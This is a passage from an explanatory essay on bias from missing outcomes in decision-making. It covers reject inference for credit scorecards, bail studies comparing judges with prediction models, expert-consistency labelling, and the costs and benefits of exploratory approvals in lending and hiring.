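For example, a lender might take a sample of 1,000 rejected applicants and label the 20 safest as repayers and the 40 riskiest as defaulters. Labelling more defaulters than repayers moves the training data towards the mix of repayers and defaulters among all applicants. The logistic regression assigns the labels because it can extend a pattern beyond the approved applicants, which decision trees can't do, and because its probabilities are less extreme. Using one type of model for the labels and another for the scorecard also makes the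 scorecard less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

The method is designed to remove only some of the bias from the training data. In the researchers' experiments, labelling every rejected applicant reduced the bias further but produced worse scorecards, because many of the added labels were wrong. The first step, which drops the most and least similar applicants, contributed more than any other step.

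Kozodoi and colleagues compared the method with nine alternatives on the randomly approved loans. The last column gives the average default rate if the lender approved the safest 20 to 40 percent.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejected applicants as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
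| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label by score cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's two steps, with decision trees | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the standard methods made little difference, and several led to more defaults than ignoring the rejected applicants. Bias-aware self-learning performed best on both measures. Its advantage in the default rate was about 1.8 percentage points, which would mean about ten fewer defaults if the lender approved 30 percent of the 1,967 people in the random sample, or about 590.

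Ten defaults is a small number, and the 100 results in the researchers' tests all come from resampling the same 1,967 people. The researchers report that the method beat all the others by a statistically significant margin on AUC and default rate, but a second random sample could change the order of the methods more than those tests suggest, especially for the four in the middle of the table with nearly equal AUCs.

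### Testing a scorecard with invented outcomes

In the fifth step, the researchers estimate performance on people whose outcomes are unknown, using a second method they call Bayesian evaluation. It works for any scorecard, however the lender trained it. The lender assembles a test set of approved and rejected applicants and gives each rejected applicant a probability of default, usually from its existing scorecard. It then randomly draws an outcome for each rejected applicant according to that probability and calculates the AUC, or any other measure, for the whole set. It repeats these two steps and averages the results until the average stabilizes.

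In the example of 1,000 applicants, a lender that inferred the missing outcomes using a model trained on its loans would, on average, assign defaults to 5 rejected applicants with strong credit records and 60 with weak ones. Adding the recorded defaults gives a total of 130. The model rates 50 of these defaulters as safe, or 38 percent, compared with 69 percent in the test on approved applicants and a true figure of 27 percent.

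The estimate improves even though the probabilities are much too low, because the test now includes the right number of people with weak records. The AUC estimate improves less, rising from 0.58 to about 0.62 when the true value is 0.71. The lender also can't use this method to detect that the probabilities are too low, because it draws the outcomes from them. A new scorecard that correctly disagreed with the old one about rejected applicants would do worse on the test as a result.

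This mattered less at Monedo than one might fear. The researchers compared each method's estimates with the scorecard's actual performance on the randomly approved loans. The typical error in AUC was 0.123 with a test on approved applicants, 0.128 with reweighting and 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. For the default rate among those approved, the errors were 3.6, 3.2 and 1.3 percentage points. In simulations, Bayesian evaluation removed only about half the error in the default rate, but it was still more accurate than a test on approved applicants when the researchers deliberately corrupted the probabilities.

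An error of 0.123 in AUC is far too large to be due to chance, which by the usual formula would move an AUC of about 0.8 by roughly 0.01 in a random sample of this size. There is therefore stronger evidence that Monedo could have measured its scorecard's performance much more accurately than that it could have trained a much better scorecard.

### What the improvements were worth

Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated profits, using typical American figures for small loans instead of Monedo's accounts. They assumed that the average loan is $375 at 17.33 percent interest and that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, so a default costs the lender $220. They estimated that bias-aware self-learning adds $2.97 of profit per loan and Bayesian evaluation adds $29.27.

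The $2.97 is the value of a default rate 1.35 points lower than with reweighting. Compared with ignoring rejected applicants, the default rate is 1.77 points lower, which is worth $3.89 by the same formula.

The larger figure assumes that a lender uses its estimates to decide what share of applicants to approve. If it tests its scorecard on approved customers, it will expect too few defaults and may lend to too many people. Better evaluation therefore helps only if it changes the share approved. The gain disappears if the lender loses less than about 30 percent of a defaulted loan, because every evaluation method then leads to the highest acceptance rate considered. The gain also shrinks as losses approach the full amount of the loan.

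The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the largest gain. The $29.27 figure is 7.8 percent of a $375 loan, but elsewhere the paper gives the largest gain as 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Even $21 is several times the gain from better training. Both figures are profit per loan, however, so they don't show how much a lender's total profit would change if better estimates led it to make fewer loans.

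Three of the five researchers worked for the lender, Monedo, at the time, which probably explains how they got such unusual data. The researchers had also developed both of the methods they tested. The study would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the methods repeated it at another lender.

### When staff often override the scorecard

The weak results for Heckman's approach at Monedo may be due mostly to the company's fully automated approval process. When every decision follows an accurate scorecard, approval and predicted repayment are almost the same thing, and Heckman's two equations become hard to separate.

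Kozodoi and colleagues simulated lending in which three features affected repayment but the scorecard used only two. Simulated staff who could see the third feature overrode a growing share of the scorecard's decisions. Without overrides, Heckman's model predicted risk very poorly. It did better than bias-aware self-learning once staff overrode more than about 20 percent of decisions, or 25 percent according to the paper's discussion section. Bias-aware self-learning did better than ignoring rejected applicants at every level of overrides.

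A lender usually knows how often its staff override the scorecard, so it can check whether it is above or below that threshold. The threshold is less certain, because the simulated staff always acted on information that predicted repayment.

### The German applications

A bank that can't approve anyone at random might look in its files for a variable that shows how strongly its decisions depended on repayment. *The price of a weak shadow variable* examines a 2013 attempt to do this with 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted. Michael Bücker, who wrote the new paper, also co-wrote the 2013 study.

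A shadow variable Z must meet two conditions. It has to predict the outcome Y*, and it must be unrelated to the decision D among people with the same outcome and the same other recorded features:

P(D = 1 | Y*, X, Z) = P(D = 1 | Y*, X)

To see how it works, take the 400 applicants with weak credit records in the example. Suppose the lender also records some trait that 12 of the 20 borrowers who defaulted have (60 percent), along with 16 of the 80 who repaid (20 percent). If the trait is a shadow variable, it must be equally common among rejected applicants who would have defaulted or repaid. The lender can count how many of the 300 rejected applicants have the trait. If 116 do, and q is the share who would have defaulted, then

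0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 116/300

which gives q = 0.467, or 140 people. That is the true number, and the lender found it without a single extra loan.

Now suppose that the trait barely predicts default, and 21 percent of defaulters and 20 percent of repayers have it. One more rejected applicant with the trait would then change the estimate by 100 defaulters, compared with only 2 or 3 in the first case. The equation still has an exact solution in principle, but with a weak shadow variable the data provide almost no information about it.

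The German study had this problem. It used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable because that was the least significant predictor of acceptance. But the variable hardly predicted default either, scoring 0.33 on a scale where the conventional minimum is 10.

The 2013 study used this variable to estimate that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those who would repay had 939 times the odds of acceptance of those who would not. Bücker's 95 percent range runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and Bücker hasn't proved that ranges calculated this way contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The 99 percent range has no lower limit, so at that level the data can't rule out that outcomes were missing at random. The bank's files therefore don't determine how large a correction the bank should make.

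A different variable would not have helped. Of the 13 recorded characteristics, only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, and the bank had relied on that score in its decisions. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014, where the credit score explained approval decisions about five times as well as it explained repayment.

One would expect this from a competent lender. If a characteristic helps predict default, a scorecard designed to predict default will use it, so it will affect approval directly. A characteristic that the scorecard uses only a little is still not a usable shadow variable, because its value as a predictor falls along with its effect on approval. An exception could arise if the characteristic matters in a way the scorecard can't represent. For instance, a scorecard that only adds up weighted features would miss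 a characteristic for which both very high and very low values are risky. But to recognise such a case, the bank would need to know a good deal about repayment among all applicants, and it lacks that information.

Bücker then used bounds to check which parts of the German scorecard are still supported without a shadow variable, using data on the 5,908 existing customers. Nine coefficients were statistically significant in a model trained on accepted applicants. If people who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as otherwise similar people who would not, only the coefficient for applicants in the lowest credit bureau class keeps its sign with 95 percent confidence. Three of the nine lose their significance even if outcomes are missing at random, because data from the accepted customers give less precise estimates for all existing customers who applied than for the accepted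 customers alone.

### Retraining with inferred outcomes

The lending tests so far train a scorecard once, but a lender that uses reject inference will probably repeat it every time it updates its model. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several reject inference methods over repeated retraining, using two types of model and three loan datasets. Accuracy improved from one round to the next, but recall collapsed and the models became worse at screening out defaulters.

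Accuracy and recall can move in opposite directions because defaulters are a minority. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would default. The first model rejects 12 of them and 16 people who would repay, so it classifies 76 applicants correctly. After retraining, the model rejects only 4 defaulters and 2 repayers, so it classifies 82 correctly. Accuracy has risen, but recall, the share of defaulters the model rejects, has fallen from 60 to 20 percent. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4, the lender's profit falls from 32 units to 14.

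*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found a different pattern with simple retraining and no reject inference. Accuracy fell slightly, while precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) and recall improved. Recall there meant the share of repayers whom the model approved, so these results don't contradict the newer paper's, but they don't confirm them either. Such simulations use data only on people who received credit, so they show how errors build up over several rounds, but not how large those errors would be among the riskier people whom the original lenders refused.

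Whether reject inference appears to work can also depend on the measure used. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* (2026) proposes a method that is competitive with established ones on AUC but consistently beats them on a new measure designed for reject inference. A lender should therefore look at defaults and profit before adopting a method for its better score.

### How training and evaluation compare

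The two lenders that have outcomes for people they would normally reject differ in almost every respect, but both had a bigger problem with evaluation than with training.

| | Share accepted | Error in AUC when tested on approved applicants | AUC lost by training on approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 lender, normal rule | 67% | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 1997 lender, strictest rule | 20% | 0.083 | 0.023 |
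| Monedo | 20–40% | 0.123 | At least 0.018 |

For Monedo, the last column shows what bias-aware self-learning recovered, because nobody could train a model on every applicant's outcome. A lender that accepts most applicants has little to gain from reject inference. A lender that accepts few may gain something from a careful method, but could easily lose by choosing a standard one. It has a much stronger reason to stop evaluating its scorecard only on approved customers than to adopt reject inference.

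It is harder to say which strict lenders would benefit from better training. In the simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, bias-aware self-learning helped only at acceptance rates below 20 percent, and helped most when 2 to 5 percent of approved applicants defaulted. But it also helped at Monedo, which accepted more than 20 percent of applicants and had a 39 percent default rate among its borrowers. The number of features may partly explain this, because the gains at Monedo were smaller when the researchers used fewer features.

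More random approvals would settle this, preferably at lenders with loan officers as well as automated ones, and over several rounds of retraining. A lender can compare two scorecards without a random sample of all applicants. For example, its current scorecard might ignore rejected applicants while a new one uses reject inference, with each approving 30 percent of applicants. If nine tenths of the people each would approve are the same, any difference in default rates must come from the remaining tenth. The lender already has outcomes for the people only the current scorecard would approve, so it needs to lend only to a random selection of those only the new one would approve. If about 40 percent of the people the scorecards disagree about default, roughly 190 of these new loans, compared with 190 existing ones, would be enough to detect a difference of one percentage point in the overall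 default rate. Detecting the same difference by approving applicants at random from the whole population would take about 6,400 loans.

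## Do human decision-makers know something the records leave out?

Two lenders have outcomes for people they would normally refuse, but both used scorecards for their ordinary decisions. Their data therefore can't show whether a loan officer learns anything useful from meeting applicants.

Much of the disagreement about missing outcomes depends on whether decision-makers know something the records leave out. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the officer rejected 300 of the 400 people with weak credit records. If the officer's impressions were noise, those 300 would default at the same 20 percent rate as the 100 who got loans, and a model trained on the loans would estimate their risk correctly. An officer who acts on whims even produces good training data, because the whims give every kind of applicant some chance of approval for reasons unrelated to repayment. If the impressions were informative,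 as the example assumes, the same model would understate the rejected applicants' risk. If the impressions misled the officer into rejecting the safer of two similar applicants, the model would overstate that risk.

The most detailed evidence comes from bail courts, where rotas give different judges similar cases.

### A model and the judges of New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only that risk, so the researchers trained their model to predict it. When they report reductions in "crime" in New York, they mean missed court dates.

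The model was an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained the model on released defendants in 80 percent of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 110,938 cases.

Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court and 62.7 percent were rearrested, so the judges had not picked out a safe half of this group.

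But these figures don't prove that the judges misjudged anyone. They may have detained the half who were even riskier and knowingly released the others, because they thought jail was too harsh a way to prevent a missed court date. To find out whether the judges had misjudged the risk or knowingly tolerated it, the researchers compared judges with each other.

### Whom the stricter judges detained

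"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing only judges who sat in the same court at similar times. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the paper's model did, all its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent. Only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of predicted risk.

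The second group's extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Using contraction, the researchers calculated that the model could have reduced them by 20.1 percent by selecting the same number of people to detain from those the lenient group released. It could have matched the judges' 9.9 percent reduction by detaining an extra 2.8 percent of defendants instead of 6.6 percent.

This comparison could make the model look better than it is if the lenient judges were unusually good at judging risk from things the records leave out. To check, the researchers trained a model on the defendants the lenient judges released and applied it to those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been better at this, the stricter judges' defendants would have missed court more often than predicted. They missed court about as often as predicted at every level of risk.

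The same check can also test for private knowledge in general. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with identical records. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss court, or 20 percent. The lenient judge releases 80. If the judges' impressions are noise, about 16 of the 80 will miss court, which is the same rate. If both judges can spot the riskier people and detain them first, the lenient judge's extra 20 will be riskier than the other 60. If, say, 8 of them miss court, the lenient judge's rate rises to 25 percent, and a model trained on that judge's cases will predict too many failures for the strict judge. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such pattern. Judges' impressions may therefore have had little to do with who missed court, at least for defendants whom some judges would release and others wouldn't. Or the lenient judges may have been better at reading people, and this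 happened to cancel out the extra risk they took.

Another of their checks is less conclusive. They tested whether defendants with the same predicted risk behaved differently when a judge's release rate was above that judge's own average. When the release rate was 10 points higher, the rate of missed court dates was 0.12 points higher, with a standard error just as large. The researchers argue that if judges used private information well, the number would be negative, because they would release more people when the defendants seemed reassuring. But if a judge released more people because of a lenient mood that day, private information would make the number positive, since the judge would be releasing riskier people than usual. A result near zero could be a mixture of the two effects.

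### Releasing people the judges detained

The study's best-known figures come from a different exercise, in which the model ranks all defendants and the court releases the safest. At the judges' release rate, this would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could have detained 42 percent fewer people (15.4 percent of defendants instead of 26.4 percent) with the same level of missed court dates.

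This policy would release some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers assigned these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random. They did the same with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. Those data don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient judges with strict ones.

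| Finding | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those missed court | Recorded outcomes only |
| A third of the second group's extra detentions came from the riskiest 12% | Judges receiving similar cases |
| The model could match the stricter groups' results with 48% as many extra detentions, on average | Judges receiving similar cases, and lenient judges being no better at reading people |
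| New York: 24.7% fewer missed court dates, or 42% fewer people detained | Imputed outcomes for detained defendants |
| 40 counties: 18.8% less crime (including rearrests), or 24.5% fewer people detained | Imputed outcomes for detained defendants |

If judges detained people because of something the records don't mention, such as a gang tattoo, imputation would make releasing them look safer than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues respond that when the release rate stays the same, most of the improvement comes from detaining high-risk people whom the judges released, and whose outcomes are on record. They also tested how much the results change if detained people were riskier than they looked. If the most lenient judges release 70 percent of people at some level of predicted risk, the test uses the model's prediction for 70 percent of them. It multiplies the predicted risk of the other 30 percent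 by a factor α, capping the result at 100 percent.

The most extreme version assumes that everyone the lenient group would detain would have missed court. Even then, the policy would reduce missed court dates by about 14 percent at the same release rate, or detentions by about 19 percent at the same rate of missed court dates. This is not quite the worst case, because the estimate still relies on the model's predictions for people whom typical judges detain but the most lenient judges release, who make up roughly a third of all those detained.

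### Judges compared with predictions of themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This "predicted judge" is trained without data on who missed court and captures only how judges usually treat people with a given record, so it leaves out whatever a judge noticed in the courtroom. If those impressions help, real judges should make better decisions than the predicted judge.

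The real judges did worse than the predicted judge, a model that imitates judges' decisions. With the same number of extra detentions, the predicted judge would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for the second group of judges. The model might have had an unfair advantage because it averaged the habits of many judges, so the researchers built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These also outperformed the real judges. The researchers conclude that the unrecorded information adds noise rather than signal.

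That conclusion is stronger than the test can support, because a judge can have useful information and still use it badly. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and detains 200 people.

| | Short criminal record | Long criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Would miss court if released | 50 | 200 |
| Detained by the judge | 50 | 150 |
| Detained who would have missed court | 10 | 66 |

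The real judge prevents 76 missed court dates. Because the judge is more likely to detain people with long records, the predicted judge fills all 200 places from that group. On average, 40 percent of them would have missed court, so the predicted judge prevents 80 missed dates, four more than the real judge.

Yet the real judge did know something about defendants' risk that their records didn't show. Among defendants with short records, 20 percent of those detained would have missed court, compared with 9 percent of those released. For long records, the figures are 44 and 38 percent. The judge too often let impressions outweigh the record. A model trained on the released defendants would still underestimate the risk of defendants as a whole, so even if a predicted judge does better than the real one, that doesn't mean outcomes are missing at random.

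### When experts agree

Impressions of one person aren't the only thing missing from the records. Experienced people may also know how a whole type of case tends to turn out, including types that they always reject. The expert-consistency method of De-Arteaga and colleagues tries to recover this knowledge from the decisions themselves:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded features.
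2. Find the rejected cases whose predicted chance of approval was very low, such as below 5 percent.
3. Label those cases with the outcome that the experts evidently expected.
4. Train the final model on these labels together with the real outcomes.

The researchers tested the method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the researchers could see whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only if someone had investigated. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables for each report. An uninvestigated report corresponds to a rejected applicant, but the label the method adds is the good outcome, no placement.

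The extra labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, because the workers were rarely consistent enough about the reports they dismissed. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more reports and were always right to do so. On the altered data, a model trained only on investigated reports did poorly on part of the range, and a test on investigated reports couldn't detect this. The experiment shows that the method works when experts agree and are right, but not how often they are right when they agree.

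Experts can also agree on a decision without being sure of the outcome. If a default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns, every competent officer will reject applicants who have a 40 percent chance of default. Labelling them all as defaulters records that risk as 100 percent, although most would have repaid. Experts may also agree because they have no choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention people in New Hampshire who may be ineligible for bail because of the charge against them. Judges will detain such people consistently because of the law, so their agreement doesn't show that they know how those people would behave if released.

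Experts can share a prejudice too, and the method cannot distinguish it from expertise. If every call worker were too quick to dismiss reports about a certain kind of family, the model would learn to do the same from the added labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this danger and leave it for later work.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the method that addresses a different weakness. When only one expert assesses each case, apparent agreement may be the habit of one person who handles all the cases of that type. The new method estimates whether the pattern holds across experts before treating it as a label. The paper reports that it predicted better than learning from outcomes alone or from decisions alone, both in clinical simulations and on child welfare data. The check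 protects against one worker's quirks but would not catch a prejudice that all the experts share.

### Judges who override a risk score

The New York comparisons mostly average over many judges, so they could hide a few who read people well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) looked for such judges in a city where judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90 percent of the judges there did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10 percent did better.

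Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges detained 12 percent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. For each judge, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among the people released, counting missed court dates and new arrests, with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of people. Some of the people the algorithm would have released had been detained, so the researchers estimated its rate by extrapolating across judges.

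On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. The researchers split the judges into a weaker group, who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of everyone else. The weaker group's rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the stronger group's was 1.5 points below.

The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often and treated the information it used in much the same way. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training didn't distinguish them either. Police work was the only background characteristic that did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

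The weaker and stronger judges differed in how they used information outside the algorithm. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though these facts were poor predictors of misconduct. They were more lenient than the stronger judges towards people with aggravating factors noted in their file, though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges also attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

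The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

The researchers repeated the predicted-judge test for each group. The imitations of the two groups performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than their imitations and the weaker judges did worse. This is weak evidence that the groups really differ, because the researchers had already sorted the judges by how well they did. Better evidence comes from splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, the rate in the later cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it.

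A persistent difference between judges could also come from the conditions they set for release, rather than from better predictions. The stronger judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If those conditions improve behaviour, some of the judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is skill at managing people afterwards.

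### How much depends on the extrapolation

The working paper also reports that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This claim is more fragile than the comparison with the algorithm. Judges released 83 percent of defendants. Among those released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, while the extrapolated rate for all defendants is 14.7 percent. Together, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of those detained would have committed misconduct if released.

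The implied rate of 9 percent for detained people is surprisingly low. If they had behaved like released people with the same recommendation, the rate would be about 21 percent, and the average judge would have done slightly better than chance. Either the judges tended to detain the safer of two similar defendants, or the extrapolated rate is too low. A standard error of 1 point for the overall rate becomes nearly 6 points for the detained group, so the gap between 9 and 21 percent is only about two standard errors.

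The comparison with the algorithm holds up better. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share rose to 95 percent when they replaced the city's simple points system with a model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used.

### Where private knowledge is likely to matter

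In both bail studies, the typical judge would have done better by relying less on impressions. Using released defendants to predict how detained ones would behave is therefore less dangerous than the loan officer example suggests. If decision-makers sometimes reject the safer of two similar people, lenders have another reason to doubt the Australian study's assumption that applicants without loans are at least as risky as similar borrowers.

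Some decisions also vary for reasons unrelated to the person being judged. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compares bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because they made leniency less risky for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that just before a re-election vote, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Departures from a score therefore don't always reflect private knowledge.

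The bail results don't apply everywhere, though. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decide from a written report before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so they have little chance to notice anything else. A loan officer who spends an hour going through a firm's accounts with its owner has a much better chance. In the heart study by Schubert and colleagues, doctors were evidently responding to real signs of disease that didn't show on the ECG, and a model that ignored this ranked untested patients backwards. Private knowledge is probably most valuable where the decision-maker examines the person and the records given to the model contain little detail.

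The bail studies suggest that, before adopting Heckman's approach, a lender whose staff often override its scorecard should check whether the overrides are based on information that predicts repayment.

### Separating knowledge from noise

A lender could check by asking its officers to write down each applicant's chance of default after the interview, then lending to a random sample of those they reject. If, among applicants with the same recorded features, those the officers rated as riskier default more often, the officers know something the records leave out. If there is no relation, their impressions add no information, and if the relation is reversed, their impressions mislead them. Written estimates matter because an officer might judge risk well but make inconsistent decisions, like the judge who was outperformed by a model trained to imitate the judge's own decisions.

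In the example, a 10 percent sample of the rejected applicants with weak credit records would be 30 people. About 6 would default if the officer's impressions were noise, and about 14 if they were as informative as the example assumes, so even this small sample would probably show which is true. Subtler knowledge would take much longer to detect, because the lender would need about 1,100 loans in each group to distinguish a default rate of 25 percent among rejected applicants from 20 percent among similar approved ones.

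A court can't easily release a random sample of the people its judges want to detain, but it could have two judges assess every case separately and choose by lot whose decision counts. Sometimes the deciding judge would release a person the other judge wanted to detain. The court could then check whether these people behave worse than people with the same record whom both judges wanted to release. This would test the other judge's knowledge without releasing anyone against the deciding judge's wishes, but the court would learn nothing about defendants whom both judges would detain.

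## What deliberate approvals cost, and who bears the cost

Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants would show whether a loan officer's impressions are worth anything, but some of those borrowers will default. If the lender considers only its own money, exploration pays when

expected loss on the extra approvals < expected gain per later applicant × number of later applicants

In the lottery, the lender with 1,000 applicants makes loans to 36 of the 360 people its officer rejected. It should expect 20.5 repayments and 15.5 defaults. If each repaid loan earns 1 unit and each default loses 4, the lender should expect to earn 20.5 units and lose 62, a net cost of 41.5 units.

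The gain depends on what the lender would otherwise have done. If it was planning to drop its officer and approve everybody, it would expect a profit of 350 units at the extrapolated default rate of 13 percent, compared with 315 under the officer, but would lose 100 at the true rate of 22 percent. The lottery would probably reveal the mistake and save the lender 415 units per 1,000 applicants. If the lender had no such plan and the results confirm the officer's rejections, it gains nothing. The lender can't know the results beforehand, so it has to average the gain over the possible results.

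Suppose this average is 0.01 units per later applicant, which would raise the lender's profit by about 3 percent. The lottery then recovers its cost after 4,150 later applicants. A lender with 1,000 applicants a month reaches that number in about four months, but one with 100 a month needs about three and a half years.

By then the results may be out of date, because applicants and the economy change. If the results lose a fixed share of their value each month, the total gain is the first month's gain divided by that share. The table shows what remains after subtracting the 41.5 units.

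| Applicants per month | Loses 5% a month | Loses 10% a month | Loses 25% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −21.5 | −31.5 | −37.5 |
| 1,000 | 158.5 | 58.5 | −1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,958.5 | 958.5 | 358.5 |

These figures are for a lender that can use the results immediately. If it has to wait a year to see who repays, and the knowledge loses 10 percent of its value each month, 72 percent of the value will be gone by then. The lender with 1,000 applicants a month would then gain only 28 units from a test that cost 41.5.

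### An algorithm that interviews unfamiliar applicants

In their hiring study, Li and colleagues estimated what a real employer would lose by exploring. They compared the interview choices of the firm's recruiters, an ordinary prediction model, and the same model with a bonus for exploration. They trained both models on applicants from 2016 and 2017, then used them to choose among the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Each model had to choose as many people per month as the recruiters did.

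The ordinary model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model ranked them by

predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Predictions are more uncertain for people whose education, work history or other features are rare in the training data. An unfamiliar applicant with a predicted chance of 10 percent and an uncertainty of 5 points scores about 20, ahead of a familiar one with a predicted chance of 15 percent and an uncertainty of 1 point, who scores about 17.

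| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Asian | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| White | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

About 13 percent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The demographic rows are unaffected by missing outcomes because the firm recorded these details for every applicant. Many of the people selected by the two models were never interviewed, so the models' hiring rates involve missing outcomes.

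The researchers dealt with this in three ways. First, they compared the exploring model with a model trained to imitate the recruiters, using only people who had been interviewed. Each model selected half of these people. The firm had hired 17 percent of those selected only by the exploring model and 6 percent of those selected only by the imitating model.

They then reweighted the interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants who weren't interviewed, which gave the estimates in the table. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which is easier to believe here than for a loan officer's decisions, because the recruiters never met the applicants and had little information beyond the models' inputs.

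Finally, the researchers used the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners. If recruiters were good at spotting something missing from the data, the strict screeners should have passed better candidates than the lenient ones, but they didn't. Among people who got an interview only because their screener was lenient, the firm hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3 percent of those with low scores. This 2.2-point difference favours the model, but it is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points.

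Exploration therefore appears to sacrifice few hires at this firm. The exploring model did much better than the recruiters, but it produced an estimated 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary prediction model. By the end of the period, the two models' estimated hiring rates were almost identical.

There is less evidence that exploration improved later decisions enough to justify it. The researchers saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. One reason may be that they could update a model only with data on people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, whereas a model in use would learn from everyone it chose.

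The researchers did find learning in a simulation where one group's applicants steadily improved until the firm would have hired all of them. The exploring model detected the improvement sooner than the ordinary one, especially when the ordinary one had rarely chosen that group. When the researchers simulated a decline instead, the exploring model sharply reduced the number of minority applicants it selected. When applicants change quickly, old test results become less useful, but stopping the tests also becomes riskier.

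### Test loans that made a profit

A large South African lender made exploratory loans and profited from them, as Karlan and Zinman (2007) report in *Expanding Credit Access*. Its senior managers thought their branch staff were too strict. In the trial, loan officers classed 787 rejected applicants as borderline, a computer randomly picked 325 of them for the officers to reconsider, and the officers approved 172 of those.

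Of these 172 borrowers, 71.5 percent repaid in full, compared with 76.4 percent of ordinary new borrowers. The lender still made a profit of about $32 on each extra loan. But it charged the equivalent of 200 percent a year, and a lender charging less couldn't absorb so many defaults. The officers also turned down nearly half the people the computer picked, so a random sample might have repaid less often. A bank holding company took over the lender before it could apply the results, so the trial doesn't show what they were worth for later decisions.

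The borrowers seem to have benefited too, on average. Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it hadn't, and about 6 points less likely to report hunger in their household. They also reported somewhat more stress, although J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty, notes that symptoms of depression fell among men. After two years their credit scores were no worse, and more of them had a score. Some of the people who couldn't repay may still have been seriously harmed, which these averages wouldn't show.

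### Who pays when an approval goes wrong

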